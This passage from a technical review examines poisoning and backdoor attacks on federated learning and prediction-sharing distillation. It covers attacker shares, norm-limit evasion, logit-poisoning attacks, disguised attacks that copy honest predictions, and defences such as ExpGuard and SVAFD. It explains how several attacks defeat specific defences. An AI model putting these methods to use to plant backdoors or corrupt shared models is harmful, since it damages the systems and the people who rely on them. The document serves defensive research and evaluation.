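*FedGuard* targets the hardest combination: a very high share of attackers who change their attack from round to round, and honest clients whose data differ greatly. It claims its method stays stable where existing defences based on trusted data do not. Mai and colleagues lost accuracy with 60% malicious clients, which suggests how difficult the problem is even when attackers do not adapt.

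### The same limit for sums and predictions

The same limit applies to a server that sees only the sum, because a server that sees every update could compute that sum itself. The sum is also more ambiguous than the individual updates. For example, a total of 20 could come from eight clients that send 0 and two that send 10, or from ten clients that all send 2.

If secure aggregation includes a size limit, though, the server may lose less than expected by not seeing individual updates. Suppose no update is longer than $B$ and a fraction $\delta$ of clients is malicious. The attackers' mean and the honest mean are then at most $2B$ apart, so attackers can move the overall mean by at most $2\delta B$. A server that inspects every update still cannot guarantee an error below $\delta B$. For example, suppose $B$ is 1, eight clients send −1 and two send 1. The honest mean is −0.6 if all ten clients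 are honest and −1 if the two are attackers, so any rule is wrong by at least 0.2 in one of these cases. In the worst case, the size-limited mean is therefore at most twice as inaccurate as the best rule that sees every update. Inspection helps much more when honest clients send similar updates, because attackers must then stay close to those updates to avoid detection.

The same argument applies to predictions. If eight hospitals give a scan a 0.1 probability of pneumonia and two give it 0.9, the right mean is 0.26 if all are honest and 0.1 if the two are attackers. The server can't tell which is the case, so any value it picks could be off by at least 0.08. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this error stays small when only a small share of the hospitals are attackers. But if five hospitals answer 0 and five answer 1, the server can only guess the right value.

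Predictions are easier to check than parameters, because a correctly labelled scan shows directly which hospitals were right. *A Data Prism* applies semi-verified learning to a similar problem, in which many evaluators each judge a few randomly chosen items. If more than one in 16 evaluators is reliable and the reliable ones make no mistakes, four items per evaluator are enough to recover almost all the true values. The theorem also allows reliable evaluators to make mistakes, as long as they make them independently. Clients that trained on similar data will often make the same mistakes, so the result does not apply directly to federated learning.

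## Whether large deployments need to inspect individual updates

In most of the tests described so far, attackers controlled between 10% and 60% of the clients. Controlling 20% means controlling two hospitals in a group of ten, but 200,000 phones in a group of a million. If no attacker can control that many phones, a server for a large system may not need the defences that inspect individual updates, and could use secure aggregation with little loss of security.

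### How many phones an attacker could control

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that the literature greatly exaggerates the threat of poisoning. Published attacks assume that up to 25% of clients are malicious. Gboard has about a billion installations, so that would mean 250 million devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1% realistic for data poisoning (a million Gboard devices) and at most 0.01% for model poisoning (100,000 devices).

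The limit for model poisoning is lower because the attacker must break into each phone to change its update. At Shejwalkar and colleagues' price of about $25 per phone, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million and 250 million would cost over $6 billion. An attacker could instead rent a network of hacked phones, but would have to avoid detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such an attacker could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

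The two percentages come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from measured attacks. They also rest on the assumption that the operator can keep out fake clients. If one computer could pose as thousands of phones, the price of a phone would no longer limit the attacker.

### Untargeted attacks at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these shares against the plain mean, with 25 or 50 clients per round. The table gives the accuracies from the paper's introduction.

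| Task | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |

The paper concludes that even the plain mean is highly robust in practice. The data poisoning results support this, but model poisoning lowers accuracy by nine or ten points on two of the tasks. The paper calls even a smaller drop, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a deployed system. A later passage gives the accuracy drop on FEMNIST as about five points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning, which contradicts the introduction.

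They attribute the robustness to random selection, since most rounds include no malicious client. On FEMNIST, 0.01% is about three clients, which together would take part only two or three times in 500 rounds. (On the other two tasks, 0.01% is less than one client, so those figures are hard to interpret.) But one appearance is enough to destroy the model if the server takes a plain mean of the updates, because the attacker can send an update of any size. The accuracy measure partly hides this because it records the highest accuracy at any point in training, so a model that trained well for 200 rounds and then collapsed would still look accurate.

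Random selection also protects less when rounds are larger. If the server picks 5,000 phones per round and 0.01% of all phones are malicious, about 39% of rounds will include at least one malicious phone. A large system therefore still needs some defence against enormous updates.

The evidence for a size limit is much stronger. With up to 1% malicious clients, attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. When 0.1% of clients attacked for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than five points with the size limit and did not fall with Multi-Krum or trimmed mean. The size limit also takes little computation. For 5,000 clients, the server checks 5,000 lengths, whereas Multi-Krum compares about 12.5 million pairs of updates. Secure aggregation can enforce a size limit on hidden updates, although proving that each update is within the limit is still slow for large models.

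### The StackOverflow test

Khan and colleagues ran a larger test with 342,477 users of StackOverflow, a website for programming questions. Each user was a client, and the model learned to predict the next word of a post. The server picked 50 users in each of 1,500 rounds and averaged their updates. The attackers used Stat-Opt.

The attack did significant damage when 20% of clients were malicious, which would take more than 60,000 devices. It had no effect when only a few were malicious, though the paper gives the threshold as 5% in one place and 2% in another. Even 2% is about 6,800 devices and is 200 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning.

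This is encouraging, but it does not show that the plain mean is safe. With 1% malicious clients, about 590 of the 1,500 rounds would include at least one, giving an attacker hundreds of chances to send enormous updates. Stat-Opt's updates were therefore probably smaller than they needed to be, since the attack was designed to get past robust rules and the plain mean has none. The server also passed the mean through Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step to the size of its recent updates, and this may have weakened the attack.

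### Backdoors in large populations

These tests measured overall accuracy, which a backdoor barely changes. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, a backdoor that always works lowers accuracy by 0.001 percentage points. *CARVY-FL* (2026) treats backdoors as its main threat for this reason. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, but they acknowledge in an appendix that an attacker can plant one simply by mislabelling data, despite state-of-the-art defences.

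In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models trained by 83,293 Reddit users and 660,120 Twitter users. On Reddit, the attackers taught the model to complete "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". On both datasets, the backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, even 200 rounds after the attack ended. Performance on ordinary text was largely unaffected, apart from an initial drop of just over three points on the Twitter task.

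However, the attackers controlled 10% of clients (about 8,300 Reddit users or 66,000 Twitter users), at least a hundred times the realistic shares. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) succeeded with one malicious client in 200, but the experiment included that client in every tenth round. If a server picks 1,000 of a million phones at random, a given phone takes part about once in 1,000 rounds.

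The earlier limit on what attackers can do when no update is longer than $B$ also shows how far a large population helps. If a fraction $\alpha$ of clients is malicious and the server picks clients at random, then over $R$ rounds the attackers move the model by an average total of at most

$$\alpha R B .$$

Over 1,000 rounds, one malicious hospital among ten can contribute up to $100B$. Malicious phones can contribute up to $0.1B$ if they make up 0.01% of a large population, and as much as the hospital if they make up 10%. The limit depends on the malicious share of clients rather than the total number, so a large population helps only because a given share of it is harder to control.

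### Whether inspection would stop a backdoor

Hiding updates is a disadvantage only if inspecting them would have helped. Dao and colleagues also tested several aggregation rules on FEMNIST, with 3,550 writers as clients, 30 of them per round and 10% malicious. The next table shows how often the backdoor worked towards the end of the attack. The fixed trigger is a small pattern, and the rare inputs are unusual images that honest clients seldom have. The optimised trigger comes from a small model that the attackers train to make the shared model misclassify images.

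| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Fixed trigger | Rare inputs | Optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 74.8% | 65.2% | 91.6% | 97.6% |
| Size limit | 73.3% | 66.9% | 93.8% | 98.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8% | 85.6% | 93.0% | 99.9% |
| Median | 54.1% | 26.4% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| Krum | 68.2% | 0.2% | 96.5% | 100.0% |

The size limit did not protect against these attacks, but the rules that use individual updates were not reliable either. Krum stopped the fixed trigger but failed against the other two, while trimmed mean made the fixed trigger more effective. Because the attackers mixed poisoned examples with normal ones and did not scale up their updates, those updates stayed close to honest ones. When the attackers used greatly enlarged updates in a single round, the size limit cut the backdoor's success from 87.6% to 0.5%.

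The last column partly measures errors that no aggregation rule could have prevented. On CIFAR10, the optimised trigger already fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any client sent a poisoned update.

These results weaken the case for inspecting individual updates in a large system. An operator that gives up Krum or trimmed mean to use secure aggregation loses some protection, but those rules would not have stopped a capable attacker with 10% of the clients. If such an attacker has only 0.01% of the clients, limiting the size of each update leaves them little influence, though these tests did not include backdoors at that share.

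### Small groups have no safety in numbers

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors with 20 clients on CIFAR10. For each defence, they looked for the smallest number of malicious clients that could break it.

| Defence | Malicious clients needed | Backdoor success | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 83.0% |
| Size limit | 1 | 90.5% | 87.9% |
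| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 78.9% |
| Median of group means | 2 | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 76.2% |

Multi-Metrics compares updates by two kinds of distance and by angle, then keeps the 30% that look most normal.

The attackers in these tests knew every honest update before sending their own, which a hospital would not normally know. The attack on Krum uses this knowledge to find the most harmful blend of honest and malicious updates that Krum will still select. But the attack on the size limit only needs to know the limit $B$. The client computes a backdoored update $u$ and sends

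$$u' = B\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert},$$

which is as long as the server allows. A small group that relies on secure aggregation with a size limit is therefore vulnerable to a realistic attacker.

Fenaux and colleagues did find three combinations of defences that withstood every attack they tried. The server first uses a rule such as Krum to exclude updates that differ greatly from the rest. It then trains the combined model briefly on 2,000 clean images, fewer than an average client has, to remove any weak backdoor that got through. The two steps must together cover every size of deviation. Suppose the first catches deviations above 5 and the second removes the effects of those below 3. An attacker can still succeed with a deviation of 4. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences leaves no such gap.

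All three combinations need individual updates as well as trusted data. A server that sees only the sum of the updates could still do the extra training, because that requires only the combined model. But this training alone failed against a single malicious client, whose backdoor worked 87.5% of the time.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is impractical in such groups because banks and hospitals sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, and an attacker would have to stay inside their systems throughout training. They therefore tested only false data from the banks' customers or the hospitals' patients, which had no impact on accuracy even with the plain mean. Their argument is reasonable for outside hackers but less so for a dishonest member or employee, and in a group of ten, one of these is enough to put an attacker into every round.

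### Defences that need a history

Small groups also have the advantage that the same clients return. This matters for FLDetector and FedRecover, which rely on clients' past updates.

Khan and colleagues did not test either method in a cross-device system, but with their StackOverflow settings, FLDetector would have no earlier update to use for nearly all users. The server filled 75,000 places from 342,477 users, so about 80% of users would never take part and only about 2% would take part more than once.

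Dao and colleagues tested FLDetector with randomly selected clients. On FEMNIST, only about 11% of the updates it flagged were malicious, roughly the same as flagging at random when 10% of clients are malicious. On CIFAR10, with just 100 clients, 40% of the flagged updates were malicious, but FLDetector still missed 80% of malicious updates.

Storage is a smaller obstacle than the missing history. At four bytes per parameter, the server needs

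$$4 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{clients per round} \times \text{rounds stored}$$

bytes for the updates. The next table applies this to the earlier network of 1,663,370 parameters, assuming that FLDetector keeps ten rounds and that training lasts 1,000.

| Clients per round | FLDetector, 10 rounds | FedRecover, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 GB | 67 GB |
| 100 | 6.7 GB | 665 GB |
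| 5,000 | 333 GB | 33 TB |

*FedRecover* (2022) considers such storage reasonable because servers are often powerful data centres. That seems right for models of this size, but a model with a billion parameters would need about 600 times as much storage. The archive also creates a privacy risk, because anyone who stole it could search every client's update from every round for traces of private data.

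FedRecover also needs the clients themselves to come back. The server estimates most of the new updates, but asks clients for exact ones in the first $T_w$ rounds, the last $T_f$ rounds and every $T_c$ rounds in between. If training lasts $T$ rounds, each client must return at least

$$T_w + T_f + \left\lfloor \frac{T - T_w - T_f}{T_c} \right\rfloor$$

times. With 200 rounds, $T_w = T_c = 10$ and $T_f = 5$, that is 33 times. A hospital can do this, but a phone that took part once may no longer have the app.

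A group of hospitals can also use its records to investigate an attack afterwards. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* proposes FLForensics, which starts from an input that the poisoned model got wrong and traces the clients responsible. FLForensics identified these clients with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in all experiments. With secure aggregation, the server would not have the individual updates needed for this tracing.

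### What deployed servers need to see

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, reported in 2021 that the mean was the only aggregation rule in practical use. They cited systems from Google, Apple, IBM and WeBank. These servers needed only the sum to combine updates, but they may also have been able to read individual ones. Researchers often assume that servers can read individual updates. Dao and colleagues, for example, give their server "full visibility into unencoded client updates" but no clean data.

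Secure hardware could let a server use individual updates without showing them to its operator. Clients would encrypt their updates for a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the server's processor. A program inside it could run Krum or enforce a size limit, and release only the new model. This would avoid slow proofs, but clients would have to trust the hardware and verify which program it was running. FLDetector would still lack a history for most phones, because they are selected at random.

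## Whether sharing predictions withstands poisoning

Large systems can limit the damage from poisoning by capping the size of each update, and soft labels have such a cap built in. Cronus did well in its original tests, but those used attacks designed for shared parameters or training data. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) introduces attacks on the predictions themselves, and a defence that combines evidence from many predictions.

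### Two reasons for resilience

Roux and colleagues study a simple protocol called FedDistill. In each round, the server sends its model to the clients, which train it on their private data and return soft labels for a public dataset. The server averages the soft labels for each public example and trains a new model to predict those averages. Unlike a Cronus server, the FedDistill server needs the public examples and ends up with a model of its own.

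They first compared FedDistill with federated averaging on CINIC-10, a larger dataset similar to CIFAR10, using the plain mean to combine what clients sent in both. Federated averaging collapsed when 10% of the clients sent random noise instead of parameters. FedDistill's accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 76.9% when 45% of the clients all sent the same random false label for each public image.

Roux and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, a soft label must lie in the probability simplex (the set of vectors whose entries are non-negative and add up to one), while a malicious client in federated averaging can send any vector in a space with millions of dimensions. Second, false predictions affect the server's model only through its training labels, so attackers cannot set the model's parameters directly.

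The comparison exaggerates the importance of the first reason, because a server can also limit the size of parameters, which would have reduced the damage from the noise. The second reason is specific to sharing predictions. The protection depends on what clients send, and distillation alone does not provide it. Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2024) found in *HYDRA-FL* that common distillation techniques for handling differences between clients' data increase the accuracy lost to model poisoning.

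### How far false labels can change the gradient

Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of clients is malicious. For one public example, let $\bar Y_H$ be the mean prediction of the honest clients and $\bar Y_B$ that of the malicious ones. The server trains on the label

$$\bar Y = (1-\alpha)\,\bar Y_H + \alpha\,\bar Y_B, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar Y - \bar Y_H = \alpha\,(\bar Y_B - \bar Y_H).$$

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the gradient for a label $y$ is $J^{\top}(h - y)$. Here $h$ is the model's own prediction and $J$ contains the derivatives of its raw class scores with respect to its parameters. Replacing $\bar Y_H$ with $\bar Y$ changes only $y$, so the gradient changes by

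$$\lVert \nabla\ell(w;\bar Y) - \nabla\ell(w;\bar Y_H)\rVert \;\le\; C\alpha\,\lVert \bar Y_B - \bar Y_H\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt2\,C\alpha ,$$

where $C$ is the most that $J^{\top}$ can stretch a vector. The factor $\sqrt2$ is the greatest possible distance between two soft labels, for example $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. If the server trains until its gradient on the partly false labels is zero, its gradient on the honest labels is therefore at most $\sqrt2\,C\alpha$.

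In this bound, $C$ depends on the network, its current parameters and the public data, and Roux and colleagues do not estimate it. $C$ could be very large for a network whose scores are highly sensitive to small changes in its parameters. A small gradient also does not guarantee correct predictions. The bound compares the model with what honest clients predict in the same round, and false labels from earlier rounds may already have influenced those clients.

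### Two attacks designed for predictions

In the loss maximisation attack, the attackers choose the prediction that makes the server's label as bad as possible, as measured by the loss $\mathcal L$ that the server uses for training:

$$\max_{\bar Y_B}\ \mathcal L\big((1-\alpha)\bar Y_H + \alpha \bar Y_B,\ \bar Y_H\big).$$

The maximum always lies at a corner of the simplex, where one class has all the probability. With squared error, the attackers' best choice is the corner furthest from $\bar Y_H$. The squared distance to the corner for class $i$ is $\lVert \bar Y_H\rVert^2 - 2\bar Y_H[i] + 1$, which is greatest for the class to which honest clients assign the lowest probability. Roux and colleagues prove that the same choice is best with cross-entropy.

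Suppose the honest mean is $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, so the attackers put all their weight on the third class. The next table shows the label the server receives.

| Malicious share | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1/5 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3/7 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

The first class still leads with one attacker among five clients, but the third class leads with three among seven. The two classes tie when the attackers' share is $\alpha = 1/3$, where $0.6(1-\alpha) = 0.1(1-\alpha) + \alpha$. With three attackers among seven, the server learns the wrong answer even though the gradient error is at most $0.48\,C$, well within the general bound of $0.61\,C$.

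More generally, attackers can change the leading class if the honest clients' average prediction favours it over the attackers' chosen class by less than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. With two attackers among 20 clients, this limit is 0.11, so they can only change labels about which honest clients are unsure. With nine among 20, it is 0.82. This helps to explain why Roux and colleagues found that small groups of attackers did little damage with any of the attacks tested.

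Attackers can change a label more easily by putting all their weight on the second class than by maximising the loss. In the example, this reduces the share of clients they need from 33% to 23%, because the second class starts closer to the first.

The class prior attack uses the similarity between classes. The attackers run a pretrained model on the public dataset and calculate the covariance of its predicted probabilities to find which classes tend to receive high probability together. For each example, they then assign all the probability to the class least similar to the honest clients' answer. If honest clients predict "dog", the attackers predict "car" rather than "wolf".

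This attack does more damage in early rounds, when honest predictions are still too inaccurate to guide the loss maximisation attack well. Roux and colleagues accept that attackers would not normally have a suitable pretrained model, but use one to find out how strong the attack can be. They suggest that real attackers could instead use the server's model from an earlier round.

### How ExpGuard uses a client's record

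Cronus looks for outliers on each public example separately, so a client that is slightly suspicious on thousands of examples may never stand out enough on any one of them. ExpGuard, the defence that Roux and colleagues propose, adds up this evidence across examples.

The server scores each client on every public example $x$ as Cronus does, by its distance from the mean along the direction $v_x$ of greatest variation. It then adds up the client's scores and reduces its weight $p_i$ accordingly:

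$$\sigma_i = \sum_x \big\lvert v_x \cdot (Y_i(x) - \bar Y(x)) \big\rvert, \qquad p_i \leftarrow p_i\,e^{-\sigma_i}.$$

The server then takes the weighted mean of the predictions. The weights carry over to the next round, so a client that keeps disagreeing with the others soon loses influence. Suppose 11 honest clients score 1 in every round and nine attackers score 2. The attackers' share of the total weight falls from 45% to 23% after one round, 10% after two and 4% after three. The server does not need to know how many attackers there are.

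This formula comes from an early version of the paper, which calls the method FilterExp. It probably needs rescaling. With 90,000 public images, an average difference of 0.001 per image between two honest clients adds up to 90, enough for one of them to lose practically all its weight in a single round.

### Tests with nine attackers among 20 clients

The main tests used 20 clients, nine of them malicious, and ten rounds of communication. The next table shows accuracy on CINIC-10.

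| Attack | Mean | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 81.1% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Random labels | 76.9% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Loss maximisation | 54.6% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| Class prior | 45.9% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 79.2% |

The plain mean was much less resilient here than the first experiment suggested. It lost 34 points to the class prior attack, while ExpGuard lost about one. On CIFAR10, the same attack lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 68.4% with the mean, but only from 86.2% to 85.5% with ExpGuard. The geometric median did better than Cronus's more elaborate filter under all three attacks on both datasets.

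ExpGuard takes very little time. Processing the predictions for 100,000 images in ten classes took 0.08 seconds per round, and 60,000 images in 100 classes took 3.2 seconds. Training the server's model takes far longer, because Roux and colleagues restart it from scratch in every round and make 80 passes over the public images. They restart it because they found that inaccurate labels from early rounds otherwise lowered its accuracy permanently. Restarting may also make the system more resilient, since the server does not carry parameters trained on one round's false labels into the next.

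On CINIC-10, combining ExpGuard with the geometric median or Cronus changed accuracy by little more than a point, and sometimes lowered it. These results do not support the claim in an appendix that ExpGuard significantly improves other aggregation methods.

### Attacks that copy honest predictions

ExpGuard does well against attackers that give extreme answers. Roux and colleagues therefore designed HIPS, which makes either attack harder to detect by restricting the attackers to mixtures of honest clients' predictions. They prove that the most harmful choice is then to copy one honest client. For each public example, the attackers can copy whichever client's answer does the most damage. The mimic attack on parameters is similar, but its attackers all copy the same client.

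Suppose four honest clients give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the only other class is "dog". Their mean is 0.7, so the label is "cat". Three attackers then also submit 0.4. The mean of all seven predictions is 0.57, so the label is still "cat", but the median is 0.4, which changes the label to "dog".

ExpGuard would also have trouble with this example. The attackers are 0.17 from the overall mean, while the honest clients are 0.21 away on average, so ExpGuard would tend to trust the attackers more. The next table shows accuracy under the disguised attacks, again with nine attackers among 20 clients.

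| Dataset and disguised attack | Mean | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10, loss maximisation | 75.3% | 68.7% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| CINIC-10, class prior | 74.2% | 65.8% | 66.4% | 72.9% |
| CIFAR10, loss maximisation | 84.8% | 78.0% | 78.5% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR10, class prior | 85.0% | 79.4% | 77.3% | 83.2% |

ExpGuard is now one or two points worse than the plain mean in every row. The gap may be larger on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs. Under the disguised class prior attack, ExpGuard appears to score 57.7% there and the mean 63.4%, but these figures are less reliable because the table has swapped column headings and a duplicated row.

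ExpGuard is still the safer choice for an operator who does not know which attack to expect. Its worst result on CINIC-10 was 72.9%, compared with 45.9% for the mean. Disguise protects attackers from detection but also limits the damage they can do, so it only helps them against a server that looks for outliers.

### What these tests assume

All clients in these experiments have data from the same distribution. Roux and colleagues chose this setting because differences between clients' data already cause serious problems without attackers. But it leaves out the hardest case for ExpGuard, an honest client with unusual data, such as a children's hospital among general hospitals. If such a client scores 2 in every round while the others score 1, its weight after ten rounds is about 1/22,000 of another client's. The memory that helps ExpGuard against persistent attackers therefore also makes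 it more likely to remove an unusual client's influence.

The tests also let the attackers see every honest client's predictions before sending their own. This is a strong assumption, and HIPS depends on it directly. But when all clients have similar data, colluding attackers could train a few models honestly and use those models' predictions instead. The assumption probably matters more when clients' data differs.

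The public data were also favourable. For CINIC-10, the public images came from the same collection as the clients' private ones. For CIFAR-100, Roux and colleagues tried two other image collections but could not reach good accuracy with either, so they used the same images as both private and public data, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

### Raw scores remove the built-in limit

Protocols such as FedMD share raw class scores, or logits, which lack the built-in limit of soft labels.

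*Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024) describes FDLA, an attack that only rearranges a client's scores. The most likely class gets the lowest score, and every other class moves up one place. Applied to probabilities, it would turn $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ into $(0.1, 0.6, 0.3)$. The result looks like an ordinary prediction. But if all honest clients send $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, the attackers need more than 37.5% of clients to change the label.

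A later attack from the same group (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation*) exploits the missing limit by giving the second most likely class a large score $S$ and every other class $-S$. Suppose nine honest clients each score three classes 4, 3 and 0, and one attacker with $S = 5$ sends −5, 5 and −5. The averages are 3.1, 3.2 and −0.5, so the second class leads. With a large enough $S$, one attacker could overrule any number of honest clients.

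The attackers change only what they upload and keep training their own models on correct labels, so those models can still identify the most plausible wrong answer. In FDLA, the attackers' models also learn from the false answers and gradually lose this ability. Tang and colleagues report that their attack reduced accuracy more than FDLA did on CINIC-10, CIFAR10 and SVHN.

The paper also calls the attack inconspicuous, which is hard to accept because a prediction that contains only the values $S$ and $-S$ is easy to recognise, although an attacker could add some noise. The server can also restore the missing limit by converting each client's scores to probabilities before averaging. In the example, the honest scores become $(0.72, 0.27, 0.01)$ and the attacker's become almost exactly $(0, 1, 0)$. The average is $(0.65, 0.34, 0.01)$, so the first class keeps its lead. The paper describes the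 shared values as softmax outputs, which cannot be negative, so a server could block the attack by rejecting predictions with negative values.

Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024), in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, describe an attack that both rearranges and enlarges prediction scores. They argue that a prediction carries information in its most likely class and in the similarities it shows between classes. The attackers use a pretrained classifier to work out how to rearrange the scores to destroy both kinds of information, then multiply the rearranged scores to increase their influence on the average. Unlike the attackers in Roux and colleagues' tests, these attackers know nothing about the honest clients.

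Yu and colleagues propose a defence that estimates what honest predictions look like and gives each client a weight based on its distance from that estimate. They report that it worked well against several attacks, but they tested it only on MNIST and assumed that at most half of the clients were malicious.

### SVAFD lets clients choose whom to trust

A server that uses secure aggregation for predictions learns only their sum, so it cannot run ExpGuard. *SVAFD* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has the clients do the filtering instead. Each client makes a table of its model's average scores for every class in its private data. It compresses the table with a hash function that gives similar hashes for similar tables, and sends the hash to the other clients. Each client then selects the clients whose hashes are most similar to its own and learns only from their predictions.

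The clients combine the selected predictions without revealing them. In a simplified version, three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 3, and hide them in the lines $5 + 4x$, $7 - 2x$ and $3 + x$, whose slopes they choose at random. The first client receives the value of each line at $x = 1$, the second at $x = 2$ and the third at $x = 3$. Each client adds up the values it receives and sends the total to the server, which gets 18, 21 and 24. The server needs only two of these totals to draw a line and find the correct sum, 15, at $x = 0$, so one client can drop out.

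Wen and colleagues tested SVAFD with 100 clients on SVHN and FashionMNIST, using four existing protocols and eight poisoning attacks. Between 40% and 60% of the clients were malicious, and the clients' data differed mildly. On average, SVAFD improved accuracy by 3% to 29%, depending on the attack. With 60% malicious clients on SVHN, the success rate of most attacks fell below 20% by the end of training.

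SVAFD can cope with a malicious majority because each client uses its own data to decide whom to trust, much as FLTrust's server uses its root dataset. It also suits clients with unusual data, if enough other clients have similar data. If a client has to choose more partners than there are suitable honest clients, it will select some attackers.

But the tests rely on clients reporting their average scores honestly, which Wen and colleagues state as a requirement. An attacker could train a model normally, report that model's true averages to gain other clients' trust, and then send them false predictions. The protocol doesn't check that the predictions match the averages. SVAFD therefore stops attackers only if they reveal themselves in the first step.

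The protocol also gives clients a proof that the server combined the predictions correctly, and Wen and colleagues claim that this works even if the server colludes with other clients. But the proof covers only the total of the numbers in the result, which stays the same if the server changes $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ to $(0.1, 0.3, 0.6)$. To prevent such changes, the client that requests the result hides each entry by multiplying it by a random factor. However, every member of its group receives these factors, up to a common multiple. One colluding member could pass them to the server, which could then change the result and still pass the check.

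### Backdoors through shared predictions

Roux, Tang, Yu and their colleagues all study attacks that lower overall accuracy, so their results provide little evidence about whether shared predictions can spread a backdoor.

A client that shares only predictions can change the labels of public examples but cannot add its own examples. If no public image contains the attacker's trigger, the attacker cannot directly train the server's model to respond to it. This is an advantage over sharing parameters, where a client can train a backdoor on any images.

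Backdoors without an added mark are a greater risk. Suppose the public dataset contains green cars, and one client in ten labels them as birds. In the first round, the average label gives "bird" a probability of only 0.1. But honest clients learn from that label. In the worst case, they too give "bird" a probability of 0.1 in the next round, and the average rises to 0.19. After $t$ rounds, it reaches

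$$1 - 0.9^t,$$

which exceeds one half in the seventh round. Honest clients with green cars in their own data would correct the mistake, and training on other cars would probably slow it down. Still, a limit on the harm in each round does not by itself prevent a backdoor from growing over several rounds. Roux and colleagues' tests lasted ten rounds, long enough for such growth, but they did not test for it.

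An attacker who can influence the public dataset could also add a visible trigger to it. This is a particular concern when clients generate the shared examples, because a malicious client could put the trigger in the examples it supplies. Freire and colleagues list backdoors introduced through the shared data among the standard attacks they want researchers to develop for testing.

### How rarely researchers test these defences

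Such tests are badly needed, because none of the 51 studies that Freire and colleagues reviewed measured an attack's success without a defence and then repeated the attack with the defence in place. Only three of the studies dealt with malicious clients, and they did so only partially.

Thirty-three of the studies discussed robustness in some depth, but mostly robustness to differences between clients' data. Many also argued that distillation is itself a defence, because it smooths out differences between clients and avoids sharing parameters. Freire and colleagues consider this argument structurally valid but note that few studies support it by comparing how often attacks succeed.

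Freire and colleagues' finding does not describe the whole field, because Roux and colleagues ran this kind of cycle, as did Wen and colleagues. The review covers work on how to obtain or generate the shared examples, and Freire and colleagues acknowledge that their search missed relevant research, including FedTKD, which tries to identify malicious predictions. Of the 51 studies they reviewed, 49 proposed some remedy for the threats they mentioned, but none measured how much its remedy reduced an attack's success.

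## What predictions and output layers reveal about private data

Clients that share predictions instead of model parameters limit the server to black-box access. This rules out white-box attacks, which include some of the most effective privacy attacks. In a white-box attack, a server uses a client's parameters to run any example through the model and study the result at every layer. It can also compute the gradient for that example, which tends to be small if the client has trained on it.

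Chang and colleagues describe a white-box attack in which the server changes the shared model to raise its loss on a chosen example, then sends the model out for training. Training sharply reduces that loss if the client has the example, and barely changes it otherwise. Cronus prevents this attack because its clients neither accept nor send parameters.

In the 2019 experiments, membership inference against Cronus did little better than random guessing, with a negligible loss of model accuracy. But the clients in that test also trained with adversarial regularisation, which penalises predictions that help an attacker recognise training examples. The result doesn't show how well sharing only predictions protects private data, and later attacks extract considerably more information from predictions.

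### Label proportions

A client's predictions reveal roughly how its data divide among the classes. For a clinic, that could mean the share of its patients who have a particular disease. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, tested this on FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus. The server picks a set $D$ of public examples with equal numbers from each class and averages the client's soft labels $Y(x)$ over them:

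$$\hat p = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} Y(x).$$

The attack works because real models make mistakes, and their mistakes lean towards the classes that were most common in their training data. A perfect model would give every class the same average probability, whatever it had trained on. In one example, a model trained on a dataset with many cats and trucks gave pictures of horses average probabilities of 0.57 for "horse", 0.22 for "cat" and 0.07 for "truck".

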